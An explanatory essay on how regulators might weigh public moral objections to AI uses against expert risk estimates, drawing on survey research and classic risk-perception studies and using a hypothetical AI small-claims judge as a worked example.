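# How Much Weight Public Moral Reactions to AI Should Get Against Expert Risk Assessments

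## Public moral reactions to AI and expert estimates of its risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used to read medical scans, draft legal letters, sift job applications and keep lonely people company. Many people dislike some of these uses, and some people think a few of them are plainly wrong. Specialists in AI tend to rate the same uses as less risky and more helpful. A regulator, hospital or company deciding whether to allow a use must therefore often settle how much the public's reaction should count against the specialists' estimate. Nuclear power and genetically modified food raised the same problem earlier, and much of the research on the problem in AI borrows its methods from studies of those disputes.

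A *lay moral intuition* is a quick judgement that something is right or wrong, which a person with no special training in the matter reaches without conscious argument. For example, someone may hear that a company trained an image generator on illustrators' work without asking them and immediately think this is unfair. *Revulsion*, or repugnance, is a strong intuition of wrongness felt as disgust or recoil. Many people who merely disapprove of the image generator would feel revulsion at a chatbot that imitates a dead child using the child's old messages.

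A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone is upset by it. A medical chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose is a hazard even if its users love it. An *expert risk assessment* is a specialist's estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For the chatbot, this could mean estimating how many of every 10,000 answers contain a dangerous dose and what happens to the patients who follow them. People also use the phrase more loosely. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rank AI risks by priority. Such a ranking reflects informed judgment but doesn't measure the rate of harm.

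### How far apart the two groups are

The most detailed comparison is a German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 71 one-line scenarios about what AI might do or become, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", and put them to 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. *AI & Society* published the final article, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales with no neutral middle, and the researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100.

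| Average rating | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value (negative to positive) | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, but their average rating for overall value was still slightly below zero. Opinions also varied widely within each group, so the difference between the groups is statistically significant but small compared with the differences among individuals.

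Brauner and colleagues then asked how perceived risk and perceived benefit combine into an overall verdict. They used linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of risk and benefit that best predicts each person's rating of overall value. On the −100 to +100 scale their results come to:

- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit
- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

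A point of benefit counts about twice as much as a point of risk for the public (0.70 against 0.36) and about three times as much for the experts. The experts' ratio is imprecise because it comes from only 119 people. The margin of error on their risk weight alone would allow a ratio from about two to about eight.

On average, experts value AI more than the public does. Nearly all of that gap comes from how much risk and benefit each group sees, and hardly any comes from how each group weighs them. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives a value of about −20, almost exactly the public's own average. But this is only arithmetic on averages, and people who already dislike AI may rate its risks higher and its benefits lower as a result. The public's answers fit that explanation better than the experts' do. People who saw more risk tended to see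 less benefit, and this link was much stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation) than among the experts (−0.30).

The expert sample calls for considerable caution. The researchers wrote to about 450 people, starting with their own academic contacts, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 93 were men and 77 came from Germany. More than half described themselves as having "basic knowledge" or being "well-informed" rather than as experts. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but dropped those answers because they correlated so closely with answers about risk "for yourself personally". The analysis therefore uses only personal risk, and an AI researcher who rates the personal risk of automated hiring as low may be right about her own prospects. Like the public, the respondents gave an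 impression on a six-point scale, not a risk assessment in the strict sense, with a probability and a size of harm.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a larger American comparison, also found experts more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year, drawing the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally, at 76% compared with 24% of the public.

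The sex imbalance in the expert sample does not explain most of the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the sample had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's.

Lack of knowledge is the other common explanation, but research on it conflicts. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion on AI in legal work, cites a finding that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. Brauner and colleagues cite another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. Explaining the technology might bring the public closer to the experts' view if the first finding holds generally, or widen the gap if the second does. Even in the first case, the public would not necessarily be closer to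 the truth, since the better-informed people rated the risks too low.

### Where they agree, and what has changed since

Experts and the public agree about many specific harms. In the Pew Research Center surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much, and over half of each lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. The public was more concerned about job loss (56% highly concerned, compared with 25% of experts) and loss of human connection (57% compared with 37%). Experts were more pessimistic about truck driving, where 62% of them expected fewer jobs, nearly double the public's share.

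O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found much the same pattern in a larger expert sample of 4,260 researchers, surveyed in the summer of 2024. They compared the answers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the public, but both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. Still, it suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about AI's benefits. More than a third of the British public thought AI could not improve people's lives in any way, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

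The public and experts agree less about regulation when the question is more specific. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared the views of American adults and AI researchers on AI systems that might one day have feelings or experiences of their own. The public leaned towards saying governments should regulate such systems now, while the researchers were close to neutral. Both groups rejected never regulating them.

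The public has since become a little more wary of AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. It also reports that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 64% to 71% in two years. Question wording affects such results, but Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in every one. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

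The expert figures are older, all from 2025 or before, and there are signs that specialists have since become more worried, at least about the most advanced systems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected, so their views may not represent those of the typical specialist. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The measured gap between experts and the public concerns AI in general and its everyday uses, so a decision-maker who assumes that experts are always less worried than the public could easily be wrong about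 the most advanced systems.

### Three meanings of "weight"

Saying that the public's reaction deserves weight can mean that it is evidence about the facts, that it shows what people value, or that the people affected have a right to a say. A single case shows how one of these claims can be true without the others.

Suppose a court wants an AI program to decide small claims. (Deciding legal cases was one of the points of tension between the two groups that Brauner and colleagues studied.) Suppose tests show that the program gets 3 cases in 100 wrong and human judges get 5 in 100 wrong, but most people who use the court still object to the program.

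As evidence, the objection matters only if the objectors know something the testers missed. People who have filed small claims, for example, may know that the written forms leave out important facts, which a judge learns by asking. If the test cases consisted of tidy files, the true error rate could be well above 3 in 100, and the objection is a good reason to check it again. If the objectors have never seen the program and dislike the idea of it, their reaction is much weaker evidence about its error rate. Having many objectors doesn't necessarily add much evidence, because a thousand people who all read the same alarming article supply roughly as much information as the article itself.

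An objector may also accept the program's error rate but still want a human to hear her and answer for the verdict. She would want that even if the program never made a mistake. This is a statement of values, so no test of the program can refute it, and skill in machine learning doesn't give anyone special authority over how much a human hearing is worth. O'Donovan and colleagues define risks as possible threats to things that people value. By that definition, an expert cannot list the program's risks without first finding out what the court's users value. The court doesn't have to honour every value it finds. If some people objected because the program ruled fairly for immigrants, the court could record that preference and give it no weight.

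Members of the public have a right to a say because they will have to live with the verdicts. They have this right even if they are mistaken about the error rate and their values are unusual, much as a patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train AI on public material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour; among practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The sample is small and the recruitment informal, but the question is useful because it is about permission. Proof that training had never cost an illustrator any money would not answer the complaint that nobody asked. A say need not be a veto, and how strong it should be depends on how much the decision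 affects the person and whether they can avoid it.

Under a simple decision rule, the program is allowed if its benefit *b* is greater than *p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance of a harm and *h* is how bad the harm would be. Evidence changes *p*, and sometimes the factual part of *h* and *b*. Values change how much *h* and *b* matter, and they can add harms that the experts left out. One such harm is losing a human hearing, which has a probability of 1 because it happens to every claimant. The right to a say is not part of the calculation, because it concerns who gets to make the calculation and whose agreement they need. Someone who thinks only welfare matters might include it by counting the resentment people feel when nobody consults them, but that resentment would belong in *h* and would give the court no evidence about *p*.

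Suppose the court uses a single weight of 30% for public reaction, and the public fears that the program gets 20 cases in 100 wrong. Blending that with the tested rate of 3 in 100 gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 20, or 8.1 in 100, which makes the program look worse than the judges. If the public has no information that the testers lacked, the court has published a false error rate. A weight of zero would avoid this, but it would also remove the loss of a human hearing and any duty to consult from the decision. No weight in between solves the problem, because the right weight can be near zero for one purpose and large for another. As results from real cases come in, the public's guess about errors should also count for less and less, while the wish for a human judge should count as much as before.

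A court could also count public unease twice, by raising its error estimate for the program because people are uneasy and then listing the same unease as a separate drawback.

A respondent who marks "AI decides legal cases" as high risk may expect wrong verdicts, or she may feel that being judged by a machine is itself the harm. The published gap between experts and the public reflects both kinds of answer in unknown proportions, so the court would have to ask its own users which they meant.

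## Finding out what people object to in a use of AI

People may object to the small-claims program because they expect it to cause harm by getting more cases wrong. They may also think it is wrong for a machine to pass judgement on a person, whether or not it causes harm. Or they may complain that nobody asked for the claimants' consent, or that nobody will be accountable for a wrong verdict.

The most direct way to tell what kind of objection someone has is to ask what would have to change for it to go away. Good test results could satisfy someone who thinks an AI judge would cause harm. Letting claimants choose a human judge could resolve an objection about consent, and making a named judge responsible for every verdict could resolve one about accountability. None of these changes would satisfy someone who thinks machine judgement is wrong in itself. Many people have more than one objection,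 so several things may have to change at once.

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, surveyed 197 people about ten uses of AI, including an AI lawyer and an AI nutrition planner. Each person judged five of the uses, gave a reason, and then completed a sentence describing when they would decide the other way. The researchers sorted the reasons into cost-benefit reasoning (it would save time) and rule-based reasoning (a human ought to do this). Rule-based reasons were more common when people rejected a use, and some of them concerned a need for human empathy or contact. The format made it hard for people to say that nothing would change their minds. Anyone who rejected an AI teacher, for example, was asked to finish a sentence saying that it should be developed if some condition held, and making up a condition is easier than refusing to complete the sentence.

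### Five qualities that predict public acceptance

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, used tick-boxes instead. They listed 100 possible uses, half by individuals, such as relying on an AI psychologist, and half by organisations, such as letting AI hire staff without human review. Each of 589 Americans, in a sample matched to the population by sex, age and politics, saw 12 uses from one half of the list. For each use, they ticked whichever of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. The researchers chose these five qualities from 12 candidates because they best predicted acceptability in a pilot survey of 120 people.

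One of the 100 uses was letting AI serve as a judge in small claims and civil disputes. Its average rating was 2.64, well on the unacceptable side. The equation that Eriksson and colleagues fitted to organisational uses is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality stands for the share of people who ticked it. For the AI judge, the sum works out as follows.

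| Quality | Share who ticked it | Effect on acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 5.92 |
| Risky | 0.68 | −1.12 |
| Creates benefit | 0.26 | +0.27 |
| Dishonest | 0.25 | −0.57 |
| Unnatural | 0.50 | −1.31 |
| Reduces accountability | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| Predicted acceptability | | 2.5 |

More people ticked "risky" than "unnatural", but unnaturalness lowers the prediction more because it has a larger weight. If nobody thought the AI judge was risky, the prediction would rise to about 3.7, still short of neutral. If nobody thought it reduced accountability either, the prediction would reach about 4.3. The court should treat these figures as rough hints, because the equation comes from comparing different uses with one another, and nobody changed the AI judge and then asked people again.

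Safety would make even less difference to how people rate a romantic relationship with an AI robot. Only 42% of people called it risky, but 97% called it unnatural. The equation for personal uses predicts a rating of 1.9, and the average was 1.89. With no perceived risk, it would still predict only about 2.3.

### What the three percentages mean

An equation will usually fit the cases used to build it, so Eriksson and colleagues left out one use at a time, fitted an equation to the other 99, and predicted the rating of the missing one. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability across the uses. Someone who knows how the public would fill in the five boxes for a new use can therefore predict quite accurately how acceptable the public will find it on average.

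Predicting one person's answer is much harder. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences among people and from noise. The 91.4% also doesn't show that the five qualities cause people to accept or reject a use, because the same people ticked the boxes and rated acceptability. Someone who already hates the idea of a robot surgeon may tick every negative box for that reason.

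With only risk and benefit in the equation, the figure fell to 69.6%. The other three qualities therefore add about 22 percentage points, and a survey that asks only about risk and benefit, as the German comparison of experts and the public did, would miss something. But the 69.6% can't be read as the share of public objection that is about consequences, with the rest about principle. People tended to see little benefit in the uses they called unnatural (a correlation of −0.62), so an equation with only risk and benefit already picks up some of the dislike of unnaturalness. And a person may object to dishonesty or a lack of accountability because she expects them to lead to harm.

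The third figure, 46.6%, comes from a check on whether people's verdicts influenced which qualities they ticked. Suppose nine in ten people reject a use, and people who reject a use are more likely to tick "risky". The use will then look risky partly because so many people reject it. To remove this effect, Eriksson and colleagues calculated each quality separately for people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two results. The qualities still predicted nearly half the variance, so people's verdicts don't fully explain the link.

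The fall from 91.4% to 46.6% is large, however, and has two possible causes. People's verdicts may have strongly influenced what they ticked. The check may also have introduced noise, because only about 70 people rated each use. For example, letting AI decide on launching nuclear weapons had an average rating of 1.31, so at most a few people can have found it acceptable, and an average of so few people's ticks is unreliable. Without the influence of verdicts, the strength of the link probably lies between the two figures.

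The same check suggests that accepters and rejecters disagree more about benefits than about risk or accountability. The two groups largely agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability (0.66), but hardly agreed on which brought more benefit (0.20). Experts and the public also seemed to differ most over benefits.

None of the five boxes covers consent. On this form, the people in the copyright survey who objected to AI training without permission would have had to tick "dishonest" or "risky", or leave out their main complaint.

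### Objections that would outlast good results

Ticks also can't show whether an objection would survive proof that a use was safe. An objection is *consequence-insensitive* if the person would hold to it even if the thing proved safe and beneficial. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, looks for such objections to AI. Its model is a survey about modified food by Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*. They asked Americans in 2013, when major scientific bodies already considered modified crops no riskier to eat than others, whether they agreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

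- They do not oppose it.
- The law should prohibit it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" (consequence insensitivity).
- Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much (quantity insensitivity).
- It would still be wrong in a country where nobody saw anything wrong with it (universalism).

Scott and colleagues counted people as absolute opponents if they opposed genetic engineering and wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Of the 803 people who answered consistently, 515 (64%) were opponents, and 366 of those (71%) were absolute opponents. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin later found higher shares of consequence-insensitive opponents in Europe, at 87.4% of opponents in Germany and 93.1% in France.

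Fewer people opposed AI than modified food. In representative samples of Americans, opposition ranged from 6% to 44% across applications that included AI-made art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. But most opponents of AI answered much as the opponents of modified food had, showing consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism. Absolute opponents were therefore a minority of the public for every application.

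Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also measured moral language in AI-related headlines from a large collection of American news published between 2018 and 2024. They found a level comparable to that for vaccines and modified food. The headlines are evidence of what news outlets print, and only indirectly of what people think. A headline reporting that artists call an image generator theft contains moral language whether or not its readers agree.

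The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a few unseen variables could account for a pattern of correlated answers. A single variable best accounted for people's answers about all the applications. Someone who condemned AI art, for example, was also likely to condemn AI legal tools. The researchers conclude that people have a general moral feeling about AI and do not assess the risks and benefits of each use separately. That is plausible, but general distrust of AI companies or a considered principle against handing human work to machines would produce the same pattern.

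A single variable can describe how people differ in their ratings of AI even when average ratings vary widely between uses. In the results of Eriksson and colleagues, average acceptability ran from 1.31 for nuclear launch decisions to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. If one person rates every use two points lower than her neighbour does, one variable describes the whole difference between them, even though both rate a robot surgeon far below an office assistant.

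In the last of the four studies, the researchers went back to earlier participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which AI would have helped. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people) used AI 42% less. This is good evidence that the answers reflect a lasting attitude and that people will give something up for it. It doesn't show that they have failed to think, since someone who boycotts a shop because of how it treats its staff also goes without useful products.

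The most useful finding for a decision-maker may be that people who moralized AI typically defended their opposition in practical terms. If the court took them at their word, it might spend a year reducing the program's errors and find that they objected as much as before.

### Whether refusing to change one's mind means not reasoning

Michael Inzlicht, one of the co-authors, draws a much stronger conclusion. In a talk announced in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), he argued that moralization makes a person ignore evidence and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict".

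The survey answers don't support a claim that strong, because a person who holds a principle would give the same answers. Suppose a survey asked whether judges should be free to take bribes from both sides if this made their verdicts more accurate. Most people would say no, however large the improvement, because they would be applying a principle, perhaps one they had thought about carefully. In the food study, Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72% of the people who answered consistently were absolute opponents. It would be odd to infer that these opponents had stopped reasoning about the issue.

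Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, doubted that such answers even show indifference to harm. They pointed out that almost anyone would want child prostitution prohibited however great its benefits, although the reason for prohibiting it is that it harms children. People cannot imagine a world in which it does good. They also reanalysed the food data. Among absolute opponents, those who saw more risk wanted stricter regulation, and this link was somewhat stronger (a coefficient of 0.56) than among people who were not absolutists (0.41). If absolute opponents ignored harm, the link should have been weaker among them.

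The three original authors rejected this conclusion. The reanalysis can't settle the matter, because people who already condemn modified food may rate it as riskier for that reason, which would produce the same link. But the point about wording is sound, since someone who agrees with the "no matter how great" statement may object on principle, may not believe the thing could ever be safe, or may only want to say she is strongly against it.

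Researchers also disagree about the feeling behind absolute opposition. Scott and colleagues found that absolute opponents were more disgusted than other opponents by descriptions of people eating genetically modified food (5.5 compared with 4.4 on a nine-point scale), and were also more easily disgusted in general. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman argued in 2017 that the general scale did not properly measure disgust. When they used a measure they considered sound, sensitivity to uncertain threats, which people feel as creepiness, seemed to play a role in opposition, but disgust did not. If they are right, some people who say that no evidence would move them are still worried about harm that they think existing tests cannot rule out, and the court would be wrong to treat their answers as objections of principle.

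Absolute opponents may also respond to some arguments. Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported at a 2019 conference that opposition to genetically engineered food responds specifically to arguments that counter the moral objection (*In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*). People who respond to moral arguments are reasoning, even if safety figures don't change their minds.

Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, who both worked on the AI study, have replied to the point about principles. *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) accepts that unconditional moral opposition to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about moralization. Inzlicht thinks that some unconditional rules are necessary but that they easily lead people astray. For example, he notes that many populations have condemned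 homosexuality as an abomination, a view that no evidence about consequences could refute.

That is a fair warning about principles, but the questionnaire doesn't distinguish good principles from bad ones. Someone who condemns homosexuality and someone who condemns bribery would tick the same boxes. If a person sincerely answers that she would object at any error rate, this shows only that her objection gives the court no information about the program's actual error rate. The court would have to consider her principle on its merits, by asking what reasons support it and who would be worse off if it were followed.

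### Questions that separate the objections

Asking people whether a use of AI is morally wrong isn't enough to show whether they object on principle or because of the outcomes they expect. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking, for example, whether using them is morally unacceptable. Someone could agree because she expects such weapons to kill more civilians. The researchers acknowledge that to study opposition that depends on outcomes, they would need questions that vary the weapons' performance, legality or harm to civilians.

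Simon Friis and James Riley varied the outcome in a working paper on automating jobs, described in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). They collected 23,570 ratings covering 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations given AI's capabilities at the time, and 58% when AI was described as outperforming humans at lower cost. Another 12%, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, remained off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. These figures are shares of occupations, whereas the moralization study counted people, so the 12% is compatible with most opponents objecting regardless of the consequences.

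Administrative law judges scored 5.62 on the seven-point repugnance scale, close to clergy at 5.91 and far above file clerks at 2.17. The small-claims court therefore shouldn't expect good results alone to overcome people's objections. Friis and Riley's description also changed quality and cost together and left out consent, so the court would need to ask about each of the three separately.

| Question for people who use the court | What the answer helps to identify |
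|---|---|
| Should the court use the program? Would you use it yourself? | Whether the person opposes the use or just doesn't want it for herself |
| Out of 100 cases, how many would the program get wrong? How many would a judge get wrong? | A claim about harm that tests can check |
| Suppose independent checks over two years found that the program made fewer errors than judges. Would you still object? Would you believe the checks? | An objection that depends on harm, or distrust of the evidence |
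| Suppose every claimant could choose a human judge. Would you still object? | A complaint about consent |
| Suppose a named judge had to answer for every verdict. Would you still object? | A complaint about accountability |
| Suppose all of these things were true. What, if anything, would still be wrong? | An objection to machine judgement in itself |

Asking people whether they believe the checks separates those who distrust the court's figures from those who object on principle. The final question is open-ended, so people can raise something the court hadn't thought of.

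Someone who is asked every question and has said no twice may say no again just to be consistent. The court could instead show different versions of the proposal to randomly chosen groups. Suppose 60% object to the bare proposal, 50% when it comes with good test results, 35% when claimants can choose a human judge, and 25% when it comes with both. Good results alone reduce opposition by 10 percentage points, and a choice of judge alone reduces it by 25. Most of the opposition that the court can reduce therefore concerns consent, and further testing would be a poor way to address it. The 25% who still object when offered both may object on principle, disbelieve the results or want someone to be accountable for the verdicts, so the court should ask them the remaining questions directly.

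Even careful answers are predictions about something most people have never experienced. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with experience of a use tended to find it more acceptable, although the link was modest for organisational uses (a median correlation of 0.21). People who already accept a use may also be more likely to try it. If the court goes ahead with a pilot, it could ask claimants the same questions before and after the program handles their cases.

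## Checking how accurate lay judgements of risk are

When the court asks claimants how many cases in 100 the program would get wrong, it can compare their answers with test results. Psychologists began making such comparisons in the 1970s, using well-documented hazards. They found that people are fairly good at telling common dangers from rare ones but poor at estimating how often each occurs.

### Guessing how many people die of what

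*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) studied how people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. The participants were college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Some learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the annual deaths from the other 40 causes. Others compared pairs of causes and said which killed more people and how many times more.

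People usually knew which causes of death were the most and least common, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide killed as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, trace many of these errors to *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tornadoes and murders are easy to remember, whereas the causes people underestimated tend to kill one person at a time, and many people survive them. Newspapers may make this worse. Two American papers printed about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers'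 estimates followed the coverage closely even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates (correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers). Editors may also print what readers already worry about, so the correlations don't show whether the coverage or the worry came first.

The estimates depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. People who were told that electrocution kills 1,000 people a year gave lower estimates for most other causes than people who were told that car accidents kill 50,000, in some cases by a factor of five. In another experiment, people who estimated the death rate from flu directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch flu in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average was 4,800 deaths, or 6 per 100,000 cases.

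People's confidence wasn't a good guide to their accuracy either. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply.

If claimants say the program would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, the court shouldn't give that figure much weight. It would probably learn more by asking whether the program would make more mistakes than a judge, and in which kinds of case.

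### Why nuclear power came first

In a second set of studies, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the risks*, had four groups judge 30 activities and technologies. Three were lay groups: League members, students, and members of a business and professional club called the Active Club. The fourth consisted of 15 people who worked in risk assessment. Each person put the 30 items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. Some of the resulting ranks, with 1 as the riskiest, were:

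| Activity or technology | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |

The experts' scores correlated closely with the number of people each activity killed in a year (0.92). The lay groups' scores correlated with it only moderately (0.50 to 0.62).

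When the researchers asked students and League members to estimate deaths in an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 items, even though they had just ranked it the most dangerous. So not knowing the death figures doesn't explain their ranking, and by "risky" they meant something other than the number of deaths in an average year.

Part of what respondents meant by risk was the chance of a disaster. The researchers also asked them how many more people would die if next year were a particularly bad one. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year. That estimate isn't quite comparable with the respondents' answers,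 since prompt deaths leave out later cancers. Official reviewers also called it "certain" that the study had understated its margins of error.

Disasters matter little for most of the 30 items, so the researchers looked for other explanations. They had people rate each item on nine qualities, including whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it, how well they understand it, and whether they dread it or can think about it calmly. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine scales. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary and more familiar, and dreaded them much less.

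Ratings of many of these qualities were correlated. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for such correlations, and found two. Slovic's later survey of the field, *Perception of risk* (1987), calls them dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high when a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed. Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Dread risk better predicts how risky lay people think a hazard is and how strictly they want it regulated.

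*Rating the Risks* found that four measures together predicted the average lay scores almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). These were ratings of dread, ratings of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. The 0.95 correlation needs the same caution as the equation for the acceptability of AI uses, because it describes group averages and the same people supplied both the predictors and the scores.

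### How praise for a technology lowers its perceived risk

People who see a large benefit in a technology tend to see little risk in it, and the German survey found this pattern for AI, especially among the public. That would be strange if people judged risk and benefit separately. If anything, riskier technologies probably have larger benefits, because society tends to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

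In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a single overall feeling about it, a shortcut they called the *affect heuristic*. To test this, they had 213 students rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One version of the nuclear text described only benefits, including independence from imported oil and an almost unlimited supply of electricity, and didn't mention accidents or waste. If people judge risk separately from benefit, reading this text shouldn't change their risk ratings.

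Other students read that nuclear power had a good safety record but read nothing about its usefulness. Their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all the texts, about half the attempts to change a rating worked. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and otherwise not at all.

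Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading only about high benefits lowered the perceived risk by an average of 0.62 points. Reading about high risks lowered the perceived benefit by about a point, and reading about low risks raised it by 0.74. But reading about low benefits did not raise the perceived risk.

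The replication makes the effect fairly certain, but the explanation for it is less certain. Neither experiment measured whether the text changed people's ratings by changing their feelings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and then answer both questions with an overall judgement.

Either way, the court should be careful with its own publicity. Claimants who read in a leaflet that the program is free and settles claims in a day could lower their estimates of its error rate, even though they have learned nothing about its errors. A news story about the program's high price might not raise those estimates, but a story about one terrible verdict could make people think the program is less useful as well as less accurate.

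### Risk beliefs and group loyalty

Availability and the affect heuristic would influence everyone in roughly the same way, but people also disagree about risk along social lines. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, built on older work by Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky to develop the theory of *cultural cognition*, which holds that people tend to accept the beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. For example, people who value hierarchy and individual enterprise tend to doubt environmental dangers whose remedy would be to restrict industry, while people with more egalitarian and communal values tend to take them seriously.

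In a survey of 1,540 Americans published in 2012, Kahan and colleagues found that the gap between the two cultural groups over climate change was widest among the most numerate and scientifically literate people. If such disagreements came from ignorance, the gap should have been smaller among these people. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate but can make her friends respect her less. Someone who is good with numbers is also better at finding reasons to keep the opinion her friends share.

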